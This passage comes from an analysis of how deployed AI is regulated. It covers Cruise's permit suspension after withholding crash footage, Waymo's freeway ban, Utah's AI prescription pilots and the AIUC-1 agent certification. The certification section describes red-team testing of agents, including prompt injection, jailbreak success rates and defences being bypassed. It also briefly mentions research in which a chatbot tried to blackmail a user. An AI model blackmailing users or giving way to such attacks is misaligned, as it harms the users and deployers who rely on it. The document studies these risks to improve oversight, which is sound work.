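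Cruise met the DMV the next day. According to the DMV's suspension order, the company did not disclose the pullover manoeuvre at that meeting. InsideEVs reports that the order also found Cruise had not at first disclosed all the video, and the Assembly paper describes a claim that Cruise paused the recording before the dragging began. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency. Without the footage of the dragging, a reckless human driver appeared to be at fault for the crash, and the robotaxi appeared to have braked correctly.

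On 24 October the California DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* gives two main grounds: the vehicles' performance showed they were not safe for the public, and Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. In its order on the deployment permit, the DMV found that the cars might be unable to respond safely when a pedestrian is involved, and that Cruise's omission had made it harder for the department to judge this in time.

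The suspension took effect immediately and had no end date. Police could impound any car that Cruise ran in violation of it. Cruise could still test with safety drivers, and it could apply to have its permits reinstated once it had corrected the deficiencies. KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco* reported that the CPUC also suspended the permit it had issued to Cruise.

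Cruise had five days to challenge the suspension, according to TechHQ's *DMV drives Cruise off California's roads*. The current rules keep that deadline for immediate suspensions and require a hearing within 21 days of the request. The suspension stays in force until then, and the company has to show why the suspension should not continue. The DMV's director or another DMV officer or employee hears the case, so the first appeal is to the agency that made the decision. If the DMV refuses a company's application, the company has 60 days to request a hearing. The rules give cities, injured pedestrians and passengers no right to request one.

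In 2024, the CPUC fined Cruise $112,500, and the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, fined it $1.5 million because its crash reports had left out the dragging. Cruise also agreed that year to pay a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation. Cruise never regained its permit to run cars without a driver in California. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in late 2024 and permanently ended the passenger service in early 2025. General Motors still uses some of the technology in its cars' driver-assistance system.

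### What the 2026 rules changed

According to the Assembly paper, the DMV had acted against only two companies before the new rules, Cruise and the smaller developer Pony.ai, probably in part because a full suspension was a drastic response to anything short of a disaster. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced that the department can now take the intermediate step of limiting a fleet's size or the places, speeds and weather in which it operates. It can impose these limits immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard", meaning a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation could finish.

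The DMV also now gets more information after approval. The 2018 rules required companies to send the department crash reports during testing but not after deployment, when most of the driving happens. Now every permit holder must send them. Companies with driverless cars in commercial use also report each quarter on miles driven and on cars that became stuck in traffic. The department previously learned of stuck cars from social media and the news.

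Police can issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, but the notice has no set penalty. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice in the car, and the company has 72 hours to send it to the DMV.

The CPUC's requirements did not change, as Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes. The legislature has since passed SB 1246, which takes effect in July 2028. Infobae's *Multas para los robotaxis que entorpezcan emergencias por más de 30 minutos* (2026) reports that companies will need local technicians and will face fines if a robotaxi obstructs emergency services for more than 30 minutes.

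### Which changes need approval

A company with a deployment permit has to apply again before it makes any of seven changes:

- a different level of automation
- a new type of road
- a top speed more than 15 mph higher
- a new area
- the removal of a condition, such as fog, that it had listed as a limit
- a new make or model of car
- different days or hours of operation

The company must submit an updated safety case and, for ordinary cars, drive another 25,000 test miles. It may not make the change until the DMV approves it.

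The most common example is an expansion of the permitted area. In November 2025, under the older rules, the DMV extended Waymo's territory well beyond the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and Los Angeles, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. Waymo still needed the CPUC's approval to carry passengers in San Diego.

The list does not include new software. Waymo could replace the whole driving system without applying again, as long as the cars kept to the same roads, speeds and hours. A company must even certify that it will provide updates when safety or a change in traffic law requires them. But it can lose its permit immediately if it runs functions that it did not disclose.

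California's permit specifies where and when a car may drive and leaves what the software does to the company, which is almost the reverse of the FDA's approach to retrained devices. This makes sense for software repairs but is harder to defend when the company replaces the software completely, because the 50,000 test miles would then have been driven by software no longer in use.

### A recall while the permit stands

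When a company finds a safety defect in its driving software, it files a report with NHTSA, sends the DMV a copy the same day, and repairs the fault. As with medical devices, this counts as a recall even if the repair is only a software update. While a recall is open, the DMV can suspend the affected cars immediately, but it does not have to.

Waymo began public freeway rides in California in November 2025. In April and May 2026, its cars repeatedly failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones in Arizona and California. Waymo stopped freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The recall notice, as quoted by Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), gave two possible causes: the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other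 hazards, or they did not recognise the construction zone. Waymo updated the software and began returning to freeways in July. It kept its deployment permit and continued to carry passengers on ordinary streets.

The procedure had worked as intended up to that point. In the autumn, three Waymo cars drove into an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and in early November another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November the DMV declared an imminent hazard and modified Waymo's deployment permit to bar its driverless cars from every freeway in the state (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other US markets too.

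To return, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The DMV will then review the corrections. It has not published a numerical standard of proof. By the rule of three, Waymo's cars would need to encounter about 3,000 closures without entering any to show that they enter fewer than one in 1,000. Simulated or staged closures would count only if they resembled real ones.

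The recall shows the weakness of leaving software to the company. Waymo had a strong incentive to fix the fault because it was losing freeway business, yet it resumed service with a fix that did not hold. The problem was a known one, since the 2026 rules include construction zones among the conditions that a company must list if its cars cannot handle them reliably. An outside check of the update in July might have caught the problem. It would also have delayed the repair, which matters when cars are still on the road but much less when the service has already stopped.

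### What millions of miles can show

Suppose, for illustration, that human drivers cause one injury crash per million miles. A driving system ten times as dangerous would average half an injury crash per 50,000 test miles, so it would have a 61% chance of finishing the test without one. The required mileage can reveal a system that fails every day, but it provides very little evidence about injury risk.

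Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the Assembly paper. At the same illustrative rate, human drivers would have had about 62 injury crashes over that distance. If Waymo's cars had 31, the difference would be very unlikely to be luck, because a system no safer than humans would have 31 or fewer less than once in 10,000 tries. A test before launch could provide evidence this strong only if the company drove tens of millions of miles before earning any fares.

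Even 61.5 million miles are too few to show that driverless cars have a lower death rate than US traffic as a whole. About 40,000 people die on US roads each year over roughly 3.3 trillion miles, or about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show that its rate is lower.

The published evidence on injuries is favourable. In 2025, Waymo's researchers reported in *Traffic Injury Prevention* that over 56.7 million driverless miles the company's cars had about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same places. Waymo was evaluating its own cars, but the crash reports it used are public and others can check them. The *Los Angeles Times* found in its own analysis of federal data (*California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026) that Waymo's crash rate per million miles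 is falling, although the number of accidents in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew.

Raw crash counts can overstate or understate the danger of driverless cars. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026), from a trucking news outlet, reports that Waymo cars were in 536 of the 572 crashes involving autonomous vehicles in California in 2026 up to 19 November. Waymo has by far the largest fleet, so it would dominate the list even if its cars were the safest. Nationally, the Assembly paper gives 218 injury crashes, seven of them serious, and two deaths since 2021. These totals don't show who was at fault. Rear-end collisions made up 58% of the autonomous-vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022, but the human driver behind may not always be to blame. NHTSA investigated Cruise because its cars braked too hard and drew such collisions, and closed the case only after a software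 recall.

Crash rates also leave out some dangers. Waymo says that its cars' recent encounters with construction zones on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions, so they add nothing to the crash statistics, even if they frightened road workers. The 2025 comparison also ended before Waymo offered freeway rides to the public. Cars with a good average over tens of millions of miles on city streets could still have a serious fault on a small part of the freeway network.

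Some faults are so unlikely that they show up only in use. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign less than three seconds after its driving system shut down. NHTSA traced the shutdown to a rare combination of tiny rounding errors, which the software could misread as a sign that the car was in the wrong place. Pony.ai corrected the code immediately and recalled three cars.

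### Why the suspension worked, and what it depended on

Suspending Cruise's permit took its driverless cars off the road quickly, for reasons that had little to do with how well the DMV had tested them. Cruise needed the permit to operate, so any driverless trip after the suspension was illegal. One company ran the whole fleet and could stop it from one office. The burden of proof passed to Cruise, and requesting a hearing did not put its cars back on the road. A medical device that hundreds of hospitals have bought is harder to withdraw, and losing an AI Act certificate does not by itself take a system out of use.

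Suspending Cruise was also easier because few people depended on it. Stopping a service that gives half a million rides a week, as Waymo's does, would be much harder to justify, and the power to suspend protects people less if the agency is reluctant to use it. The freeway order suggests that the new, narrower power has partly solved this problem, because the DMV could act on a hazard before anyone was hurt without closing the rest of the service.

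Cruise's cars kept driving for three weeks after the collision because the DMV first had to find out what had happened. The best evidence was in Cruise's own recordings, so the DMV's power to suspend depended on Cruise telling the truth or on somebody else noticing that it had not.

The 2026 rules reduce this dependence but don't remove it. A company can now lose its permit for including incorrect or misleading information in any submission to the DMV. But each car's recorder only has to keep sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, so this requirement wouldn't cover what the Cruise car did afterwards, when it dragged the pedestrian. The DMV can ask for more, but only if it knows that more exists. It also relies on companies to forward police notices, as the rules require.

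Witnesses on public roads provide a second source of evidence, and they probably did as much as the rules to expose Waymo's freeway problem. Highway patrol officers were at the incident on Interstate 280, and a video of it drew millions of views. Few other agents work in front of so many witnesses. If the triage agent left a patient too far down the queue, the only record might be a log that belongs to the software company.

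## Utah: AI systems that renew and issue prescriptions

Utah uses staged approval for AI in medicine, similar to California's permit system for driverless cars. Physicians first check every prescription a company's system handles, and the checks loosen as evidence from supervised use builds up. Doctronic, a New York start-up, has renewed prescriptions on these terms since January 2026. Nolla Health began issuing new prescriptions for acne in October.

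State law normally reserves prescribing for licensed clinicians. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can set such a rule aside for one company through a "regulatory mitigation agreement". The Utah Code defines this as an agreement that lets a participant use AI despite a law or rule that might impede it. The agency that regulates the field must also sign, and in medicine that is the Division of Professional Licensing. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the programme is a proving ground and taking part is not an endorsement. The agreement therefore permits a company to use its AI system but does not certify the system. The FDA wants evidence of safety before it clears a device, whereas Utah lets a company operate under supervision partly to collect that evidence.

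### The contract with Doctronic

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is still titled a draft although all the parties signed it in October 2025. The agreement runs for 12 months and allows one extension of up to 12 more, though the office's FAQ now lists a limit of two. The first term ended in October 2026, and it is unclear whether the office has extended it.

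Under the contract, the Division takes no action against Doctronic for unlicensed practice as long as its system renews only drugs on an agreed list of about 190. The system may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances. The Division also excused Doctronic from the requirement that telehealth providers keep a medical record for each patient.

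For example, a woman whose prescription for lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, has run out proves her identity online and photographs her pill bottle. The software reads the label and checks it against Surescripts, a network with records of the prescriptions pharmacies have filled. It then asks whether the drug is working and whether she has had side effects, takes other medicines, or has any allergies, recent illness or blood tests to report. If her answers fit the guidelines, it renews the prescription. Otherwise it passes the case to a physician. She or her pharmacist can also ask for a physician at any point.

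Every month Doctronic must tell the office how many requests its system accepted and denied, how often physicians agreed, and what complaints came in, and must send a random sample of anonymised cases. It must also report any patient harm it learns of. According to the FAQ, the law requires the office to audit participants, and the office verifies the key figures.

### The evidence at launch

Doctronic's proposal, which is part of the contract, relies on one study of its system, and the company's two founders are among the study's authors. The researchers compared the system with board-certified clinicians on 500 remote urgent-care consultations. The treatment plans agreed in 496 cases (99.2%). Given this result, the true rate of agreement in similar cases is unlikely to be below about 98%, so chance is not the main worry.

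But the two sides agreed on the most likely diagnosis in only 81% of cases. In at least 91 cases, they chose the same treatment despite disagreeing about the diagnosis. That may be harmless, because many minor illnesses get the same treatment, but it suggests that agreeing on treatment was a fairly easy test. The two sides could also agree and both be wrong. When experts reviewed the cases with different diagnoses, they preferred Doctronic's performance in 36.1% of them.

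The larger problem is that renewing a prescription is a different task from urgent care. An urgent-care clinician works out what is wrong with a patient today, while whoever renews the lisinopril has to judge whether anything has changed since the treatment began that makes it no longer right. If the woman's kidneys have started to fail, her pharmacy record looks the same as it did last year. The 500 urgent-care cases provide little evidence about whether the system would detect such a change.

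Four months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy largely agreed. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), it accepted that a patient's past records matter most in chronic illness, and that neither a Surescripts check nor a single conversation with an AI reliably captures them. Drug Topics (2026) quotes a more concrete objection, that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone who wants more lisinopril and Doctronic's system cannot.

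The office argues that ordinary renewals are often no better. Clinicians covering for a colleague may work through a queue of requests with little individual review, and a Utah pharmacist can already give an emergency 30-day supply without asking the prescriber. About 22% of adults in the state have no primary care provider. Some estimates link 125,000 US deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines, so a slow renewal system does harm too. The office therefore recommended that Doctronic urge patients to share their health records or accept a free video appointment, and record why any refuse, without requiring either for renewal.

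This is convincing for a patient who has no doctor, but less so for one who does, because a clinician working through a queue can at least open the patient's chart. The office's argument that full records would add little is also weak. The office reasons that the drug list already leaves out medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, but the list includes metformin and several statins, which the office uses in the memo as examples of drugs for which recent laboratory results are relevant. A few pages later, the office proposes requiring laboratory results for three blood thinners and the diuretic chlorthalidone, all on the list.

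Before launch, several Utah physicians and pharmacists from outside the company reviewed the plan and its drug list, and the state removed further medicines on their advice. This review did not test how the software behaves with patients.

### From full review to spot checks

Under the original contract, the whole system moved from one stage to the next after a set number of patients. The office has since amended the first step so that each group of medicines advances separately, and only after 250 filled prescriptions in that group and the office's approval. Nolla's agreement has a similar structure with smaller numbers.

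| | Doctronic (renewals) | Nolla (new acne prescriptions) |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians review before the pharmacy gets the prescription | First 250 prescriptions in each medication group | First 100 patients |
| Physicians review every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients, under the original contract | Next 400 patients |
| Physicians review a sample | 5–10% a month | At least 10% a month |
| Pass mark for moving on | Measures named in the proposal, without figures | 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops" |
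| Highest failure rate compatible with a clean first stage | 1.2% in each group | 3% |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a looser second stage in which Doctronic checks only 10% of cases, but the contract requires physicians to review all of them.

Splitting the drugs into groups is a clear improvement, because 250 renewals of cholesterol pills would provide no evidence about antidepressants. By the rule of three, 250 renewals without a dangerous error are still consistent with an error rate as high as 1.2%. A system that makes one dangerous renewal in 500 has a 61% chance of completing the review without making any.

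The evidence will often be weaker than that. Doctronic's drug list puts statins, blood pressure pills and heart failure drugs in one cardiovascular class. If the groups follow those classes, a drug that accounts for 10 of the 250 renewals could have an error rate as high as 26%. The amended rule also counts prescriptions, while the original contract counted patients. Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that many people come back almost immediately for a second or third prescription. Renewals for the same patient are not independent, so 250 prescriptions may provide much less information than 250 patients.

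A clean record also puts no upper limit on errors that reviewers can't detect from the file. For example, if the woman with failing kidneys doesn't know about her condition, the software can't record it, and the physician who reviews her answers will approve the renewal for the same reason the software did. A blood test could reveal the error.

The last stage is the weakest at finding rare faults. Suppose Doctronic renews 1,000 prescriptions in a month, and 10 of them are wrong in the same way. Reviewers who sample 5% of the renewals would miss all 10 about 60% of the time, and reviewers who sample 10% would miss them all about 35% of the time. Sampling riskier drugs and older patients more heavily would help, which the contract permits but does not require.

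### Five months of data

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months, when physicians were still reviewing every renewal. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the rest. They judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

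Out of every 100 requests, the system recommended about 72 for renewal, including six or seven that physicians would have held back. It referred the other 28 to a physician, though about nine of those did not need one. The unnecessary referrals take some time, but the six or seven renewals matter more, because once the system acts alone, they would go to the pharmacy without a physician having seen them.

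The office replies in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, that physicians agreed with the system about as often as they agreed with each other. A second physician reviewed the cases in which the first had asked for more information, and usually thought the information unnecessary. Of the recommended renewals, 97% were approved by at least one of the two physicians.

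Some disagreement between careful doctors is normal, so 91% probably understates the system's performance. But 97% is not a fair replacement, because seeking a second opinion only when the first physician disagrees can raise the agreement rate but never lower it. No second physician reviewed the approved renewals, and one might have questioned some of them. A fairer method would have two physicians assess every case, or a random sample, without seeing the system's recommendation.

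Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, and neither it nor TechTarget gives its size. If 91% meant 91 renewals out of 100, the true rate could be from 84% to 96%. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has since begun an independent review. The percentages cover all the drugs together, so they can't show whether any single group is ready to advance. They also measure physicians' opinions of the renewals, not patient outcomes.

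About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and rated the disagreements between the system and physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. An outside team that deliberately attacked the system had found potential weaknesses, which the office thought unlikely to harm typical users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later stages. The safety record is encouraging about the system working with physicians, but it is only indirect evidence about the system working alone.

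Doctronic's other founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests because physicians thought many escalations were unnecessary. The 91% figure would not apply to the tuned system, which would approve some cases that the old one passed to a physician, and those are likely to be harder than average. The change may well be sensible, and the state says it is in no hurry. Doctronic's contract does not require full physician review to start again after a software change. The office could require it under its general power to prescribe safeguards, but only if it knew about the change and thought it large enough.

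### The licensing board asks for a suspension

The Utah Medical Licensing Board, which advises the Division, learned of the pilot only after it had started, although Doctronic had promised in its proposal to share the results with the state medical board. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately until they had discussed it. In its letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every renewal requires a new clinical judgement about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on the wrong treatment for months or years.

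The state refused the next day, in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). It argued mainly that a licensed physician still reviewed every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. It added that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that the board's role was advisory, and that the office could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. The state also complained that the board had acted outside a public meeting.

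The state was right that suspending the pilot in April would have protected few patients. But its answer did not settle what should happen when physicians stop reviewing renewals in advance, which is what the board feared. The board, which licenses physicians, had a good point that it should have seen the plan before the pilot reached patients. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internists and medical students, wrote to the board in June urging it to press for strong safeguards and preserve physician oversight.

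The board didn't get its suspension, but the state did remove two drugs from Doctronic's list, flecainide (for abnormal heart rhythms) and butalbital (for headaches). The office also set up a joint working group with the board, and new proposals now go to that group and to outside clinicians before approval. The office plans to have its approved third-party evaluators examine the proposals too.

### New prescriptions for acne

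Nolla Health was the first company to meet the board before approval, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews of its prescriptions. The pilot, which began on 5 October 2026, covers adults with mild to moderate acne and eight topical medicines. The patient photographs their face from five angles and fills in a medical history, and the app scores the acne and picks a treatment.

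A renewal system continues a decision that a clinician already made, whereas Nolla's makes the first decision itself. The office accepts that this carries more clinical responsibility and, in return, gives the app a much narrower scope. The app may not prescribe pills or treat severe acne, and it has to stop for patients who are pregnant or have certain other conditions. These are the "hard stops" in the table. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* reports that two Utah physicians review each prescription in the first stage, and that Nolla must report adverse events within 24 hours. According to the FAQ, a severe adverse event returns the system to full physician review.

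Nolla's first stage has 100 patients, fewer than Doctronic's 250 renewals per group. Even with no failures among them, the true failure rate could be as high as 3%. That is tolerable if a failure usually means red or peeling skin, which Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, says is the most likely side effect. The result would be less reassuring for the hard stops. If five of the first 100 patients should trigger one and the app catches all five, it could still miss as many as 45% of such patients in the long run. The state could test the hard stops separately and cheaply with invented patients who should trigger one.

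The numerical pass mark is the best feature of Nolla's agreement. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) explains that Nolla cannot advance unless its prescriptions match the physicians' judgement at least 95% of the time and it has missed no hard stop. A system can still pass a raw threshold on 100 cases by luck, and the result also depends on whose agreement counts. Doctronic would miss the 95% mark with its 91% figure but meet it with its 97% figure. Digital Trends' *A US state just approved an AI doctor* reports Nolla's own pre-launch claim that clinicians approved more than 97% of its prescriptions.

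Utah has admitted other companies on similar terms. Legion Health renews psychiatric maintenance drugs, and August AI will renew drugs for chronic illness. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that August AI starts with about 148 medicines. Expect Fitness will plan pelvic floor exercises for women, with physical therapists reviewing the plans at first. The office's slides mention about 40 further proposals. The office would probably not approve the triage agent, because it has so far kept emergency care out of its pilots.

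The argument for continuing is mostly about access. A dermatologist visit typically costs $150 to $300, while Nolla's app costs about $5 a month, plus the medicine. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) quotes Dan Liljenquist of Intermountain Health, a large Utah hospital group, who expects up to 40% of today's providers to retire by 2035.

### Liability and widening scope

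Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, objected in *JAMA Health Forum* that the contract leaves unclear how far Doctronic would be accountable if its system's errors injured patients, according to TechTarget's summary. The state's own review supported her concern. The May memo reports that Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot. Its FAQ now states that participating companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must carry malpractice insurance covering AI or insure themselves.

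Each prescription also carries the name of a licensed physician, which the office presents as proof that somebody is accountable. Doctronic's contract weakens this accountability because the Division agreed not to discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI handled, as long as the physician had no direct contact with the patient. A patient can still sue the physician, but the contract largely removes the threat of losing a licence, which makes doctors careful about what they sign.

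Mello's other objection concerns what she calls "scope creep". Once customers have accepted an AI system, its vendor may be able to change it a great deal without the scrutiny it faced at the start. Pavelle hopes Doctronic can add injectable drugs, including some for diabetes, once the system has proved safe. The contract offers some protection, because Doctronic may not offer a service outside its proposal and the office's director must approve amendments in writing. But it does not specify how much new evidence an amendment needs. A new group of medicines would presumably start with its own 250 reviewed prescriptions, but a new model handling the same medicines might not. Mello has since joined the state's advisory group on healthcare AI, so she may be able to raise the issue there.

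### Licensing AI like a clinician

Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in *Health Affairs* that AI tools increasingly work like clinicians and so need something like a licence, with common standards for deciding when a tool is ready to practise. He notes that medicine introduced such standards to protect patients from uneven training and unproven practitioners. John Whyte, the American Medical Association's chief executive, wants AI that practises alone to be held to very high standards, "just as humans are", and doubts that it can meet them.

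Utah is considering physician-style licensing, one of four possible long-term models in the slides for the board. The FDA would evaluate the system's "training", the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the Division would then enforce standards as it does for doctors. Other proposals would create a new body. The *Clinical AI Services Act*, a model bill from ALEC, which drafts laws for state legislators, includes an advisory board on autonomous clinical practice. A bill in the Iowa Legislature would set up a licensing board for "autonomous medical practice", with one seat reserved for a physician and four for experts in fields such as health technology and patient safety.

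A licence would solve some of Utah's problems. Every company would have to meet the same pass marks, instead of terms that the office negotiates contract by contract, and the licensing authority would have a say before launch. A licence would also last beyond the few years that a pilot can run.

However, AI systems differ from doctors in two ways that matter for licensing. A doctor's examination covers a sample of medicine, and regulators trust the rest because a person who can do the hard parts can usually do the easy ones. AI systems are less predictable, and one that matches clinicians on urgent care may overlook a missing blood test. A licence for one task and one list of drugs, which is roughly what Utah grants now, therefore suits them better than a general one. AI systems can also change much faster than doctors, because a company can replace its model overnight and repeat a new mistake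 with every patient. To avoid the gap in Doctronic's contract, a licence for AI would have to name the version and set out which changes require a new examination.

### Ending a pilot and seeking a remedy

Either the office or the company can end an agreement at any time and for any reason, so the state doesn't have to prove that the product is dangerous. If Doctronic fails to meet its obligations, the office can demand fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem, and the agreement lapses if the plan is not good enough. Once an agreement ends, the ordinary law applies again and the system may no longer renew prescriptions by itself. The state also has less to withdraw than the FDA does, because by law a participant has no property right or licence in the pilot. That leaves the company little ground for an appeal, although the contract sends legal disputes to a state court in Salt Lake City.

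The medical board learned in April that it can recommend ending a pilot but cannot order it. Federal agencies could also intervene, because Utah can waive only its own rules. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

Patients cannot end a pilot either, but they have more ways to respond than a patient harmed by a cleared medical device. Before Doctronic's system discusses a renewal, it must tell the patient that they are dealing with AI and how to complain to the office. Patients can also complain about a physician to the Division, and about deceptive business practices to the state's consumer protection agency. An agreement waives only the state's own enforcement, so the patient can still sue the company or the named physician. Doctronic has agreed to cover claims against the office that arise from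 the pilot.

The woman with failing kidneys would still have to show that the renewal harmed her and that a careful prescriber would not have issued it. Under the proposal, the system would log every decision it makes, which would help her prove the second point. But if ordinary clinicians often renew lisinopril without checking for a recent blood test, as the office argues in defence of the pilot, Doctronic could use the same argument in court.

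## Private certificates for AI agents

Utah signs a contract with each company before its system may prescribe, but most business agents, such as a retailer's agent that answers customers and pays refunds, need no official permission. Buyers still want proof that an agent is safe before they connect it to their data, and private firms have begun to sell that proof.

The main example is AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). The start-up launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, including a cofounder of the AI developer Anthropic (Fortune, 2025). AIUC tests agents against its standard, issues the certificates and arranges insurance. The voice company ElevenLabs was the first to be certified, and the accounting platform BlackLine followed in November 2026, as Bramwell (2026) reports in *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*.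 The triage agent's developer could apply too. An AIUC-1 certificate would not replace FDA authorisation or an EU assessment, but a hospital's purchasing department might also ask for one.

### What AIUC-1 covers and who does the work

AIUC's founders say they asked more than 500 people at companies that use agents what worried them most. The answers became a list of more than 50 requirements in six areas. Fin, a vendor of customer-service agents, describes the list in detail in its guide *AIUC-1 Certification*.

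| Area | What the requirements address |
|---|---|
| Data and privacy | Leaks of personal data, use of customers' data for training, exposure of one customer's data to another |
| Security | Jailbreaks, unauthorised actions, and prompt injection (text that tricks the agent into following an attacker's instructions) |
| Safety | Harmful or out-of-scope outputs, monitoring, human review |
| Reliability | Invented answers and unsafe use of tools |
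| Accountability | Named owners, logs, plans for failures, checks on suppliers |
| Society | Misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm |

Two organisations assess the agent. An auditor, chosen by the vendor from a short list, reviews policies, production code, configuration and logs. AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. Schellman (2026), a large security auditor, became the first authorised firm in February 2026. The accounting firm Sensiba (2026) received full accreditation in November, after AIUC had watched it audit a customer-service platform. BSI offers an audit of the operational controls (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*).

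According to Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), AIUC first compares the product with the standard and helps the vendor fill the gaps. It then attacks the agent in tests, and the audit comes last. The whole process takes roughly 4 to 10 weeks, according to Fin's guide. Vendors pay annually, and in The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Underwriting Superintelligence*, AIUC's chief executive Rune Kvist agreed that prices range from five to six figures.

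AIUC bases its test scenarios on a database of incidents. Some are real cases, such as Air Canada's chatbot inventing a refund policy, and others come from research, such as experiments in which a chatbot tried to blackmail a user. For each kind of harm, the standard lists the safeguards a vendor needs, and AIUC then tries to get past them. According to LatticeFlow AI, the controls in the January 2026 version include tests for angry responses, biased or deceptive answers and high-risk advice.

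The final report shows the results and leaves the decision to the buyer. Kvist says that much of the standard concerns disclosure, because a hospital and a retailer tolerate different risks. This is sensible if the buyer reads the report, but the publicity makes that less likely. When the audit-software company Fieldguide (2026) announced its certificate, AIUC's cofounder Rajiv Dattani said that auditors could now "confidently certify AI agents are safe to deploy". Fin's guide, by contrast, says that a certificate does not guarantee safety.

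### What the tests can show

UiPath, which sells office automation software, announced that its products had gone through more than 2,000 test scenarios. By the rule of three, 2,000 independent cases without a failure would give an upper bound of 0.15% on the failure rate. But the announcement doesn't include the number of failures, and three products shared the scenarios.

The scenarios are also unlikely to be independent. *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), by Mindgard, a company that sells AI security testing, says that AIUC's library of more than 5,000 scenarios contains many versions of the same attack. Suppose 2,000 scenarios were 20 versions each of 100 attacks, with a correlation of 0.5 between versions. They would carry about as much information as 190 independent cases, and a clean result would leave a failure rate of 1.6% possible.

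Kvist said in the interview that AIUC's first round of testing sometimes finds that certain kinds of attack succeed up to 25% of the time, and that the rate often drops by 90% after the vendor adds filters and monitoring. This large improvement is probably the best argument for going through the process. But an attack that started at 25% would still work 2.5% of the time, and someone who tried it 100 times would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent.

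The improvement may also be smaller against new attacks. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, raised the paper *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which skilled people eventually got past every defence they tried, including defences that had stopped a fixed set of known attacks. Kvist replied that AIUC adds new attacks every quarter, that no system is unbreakable, and that when to stop testing is a judgement guided by what buyers will pay for. The strength of an AIUC-1 test therefore depends partly on budget.

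Nobody appears to have published evidence that certified agents fail less often in use than uncertified ones. Kvist's figures compare the same agents before and after repairs, in AIUC's own tests. Simply comparing the incident rates of certified and uncertified agents would not show whether certification reduces failures, because careful vendors are more likely to seek a certificate. Insurance claims might eventually help, but a policy available only to certified agents provides no claims data on uncertified ones. A more useful study would follow vendors that all want the certificate and compare those that have it with those still waiting.

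### Renewals, new models and lost certificates

An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months, a much shorter term than the AI Act allows, and remains valid only if the agent undergoes technical testing at least every three months.

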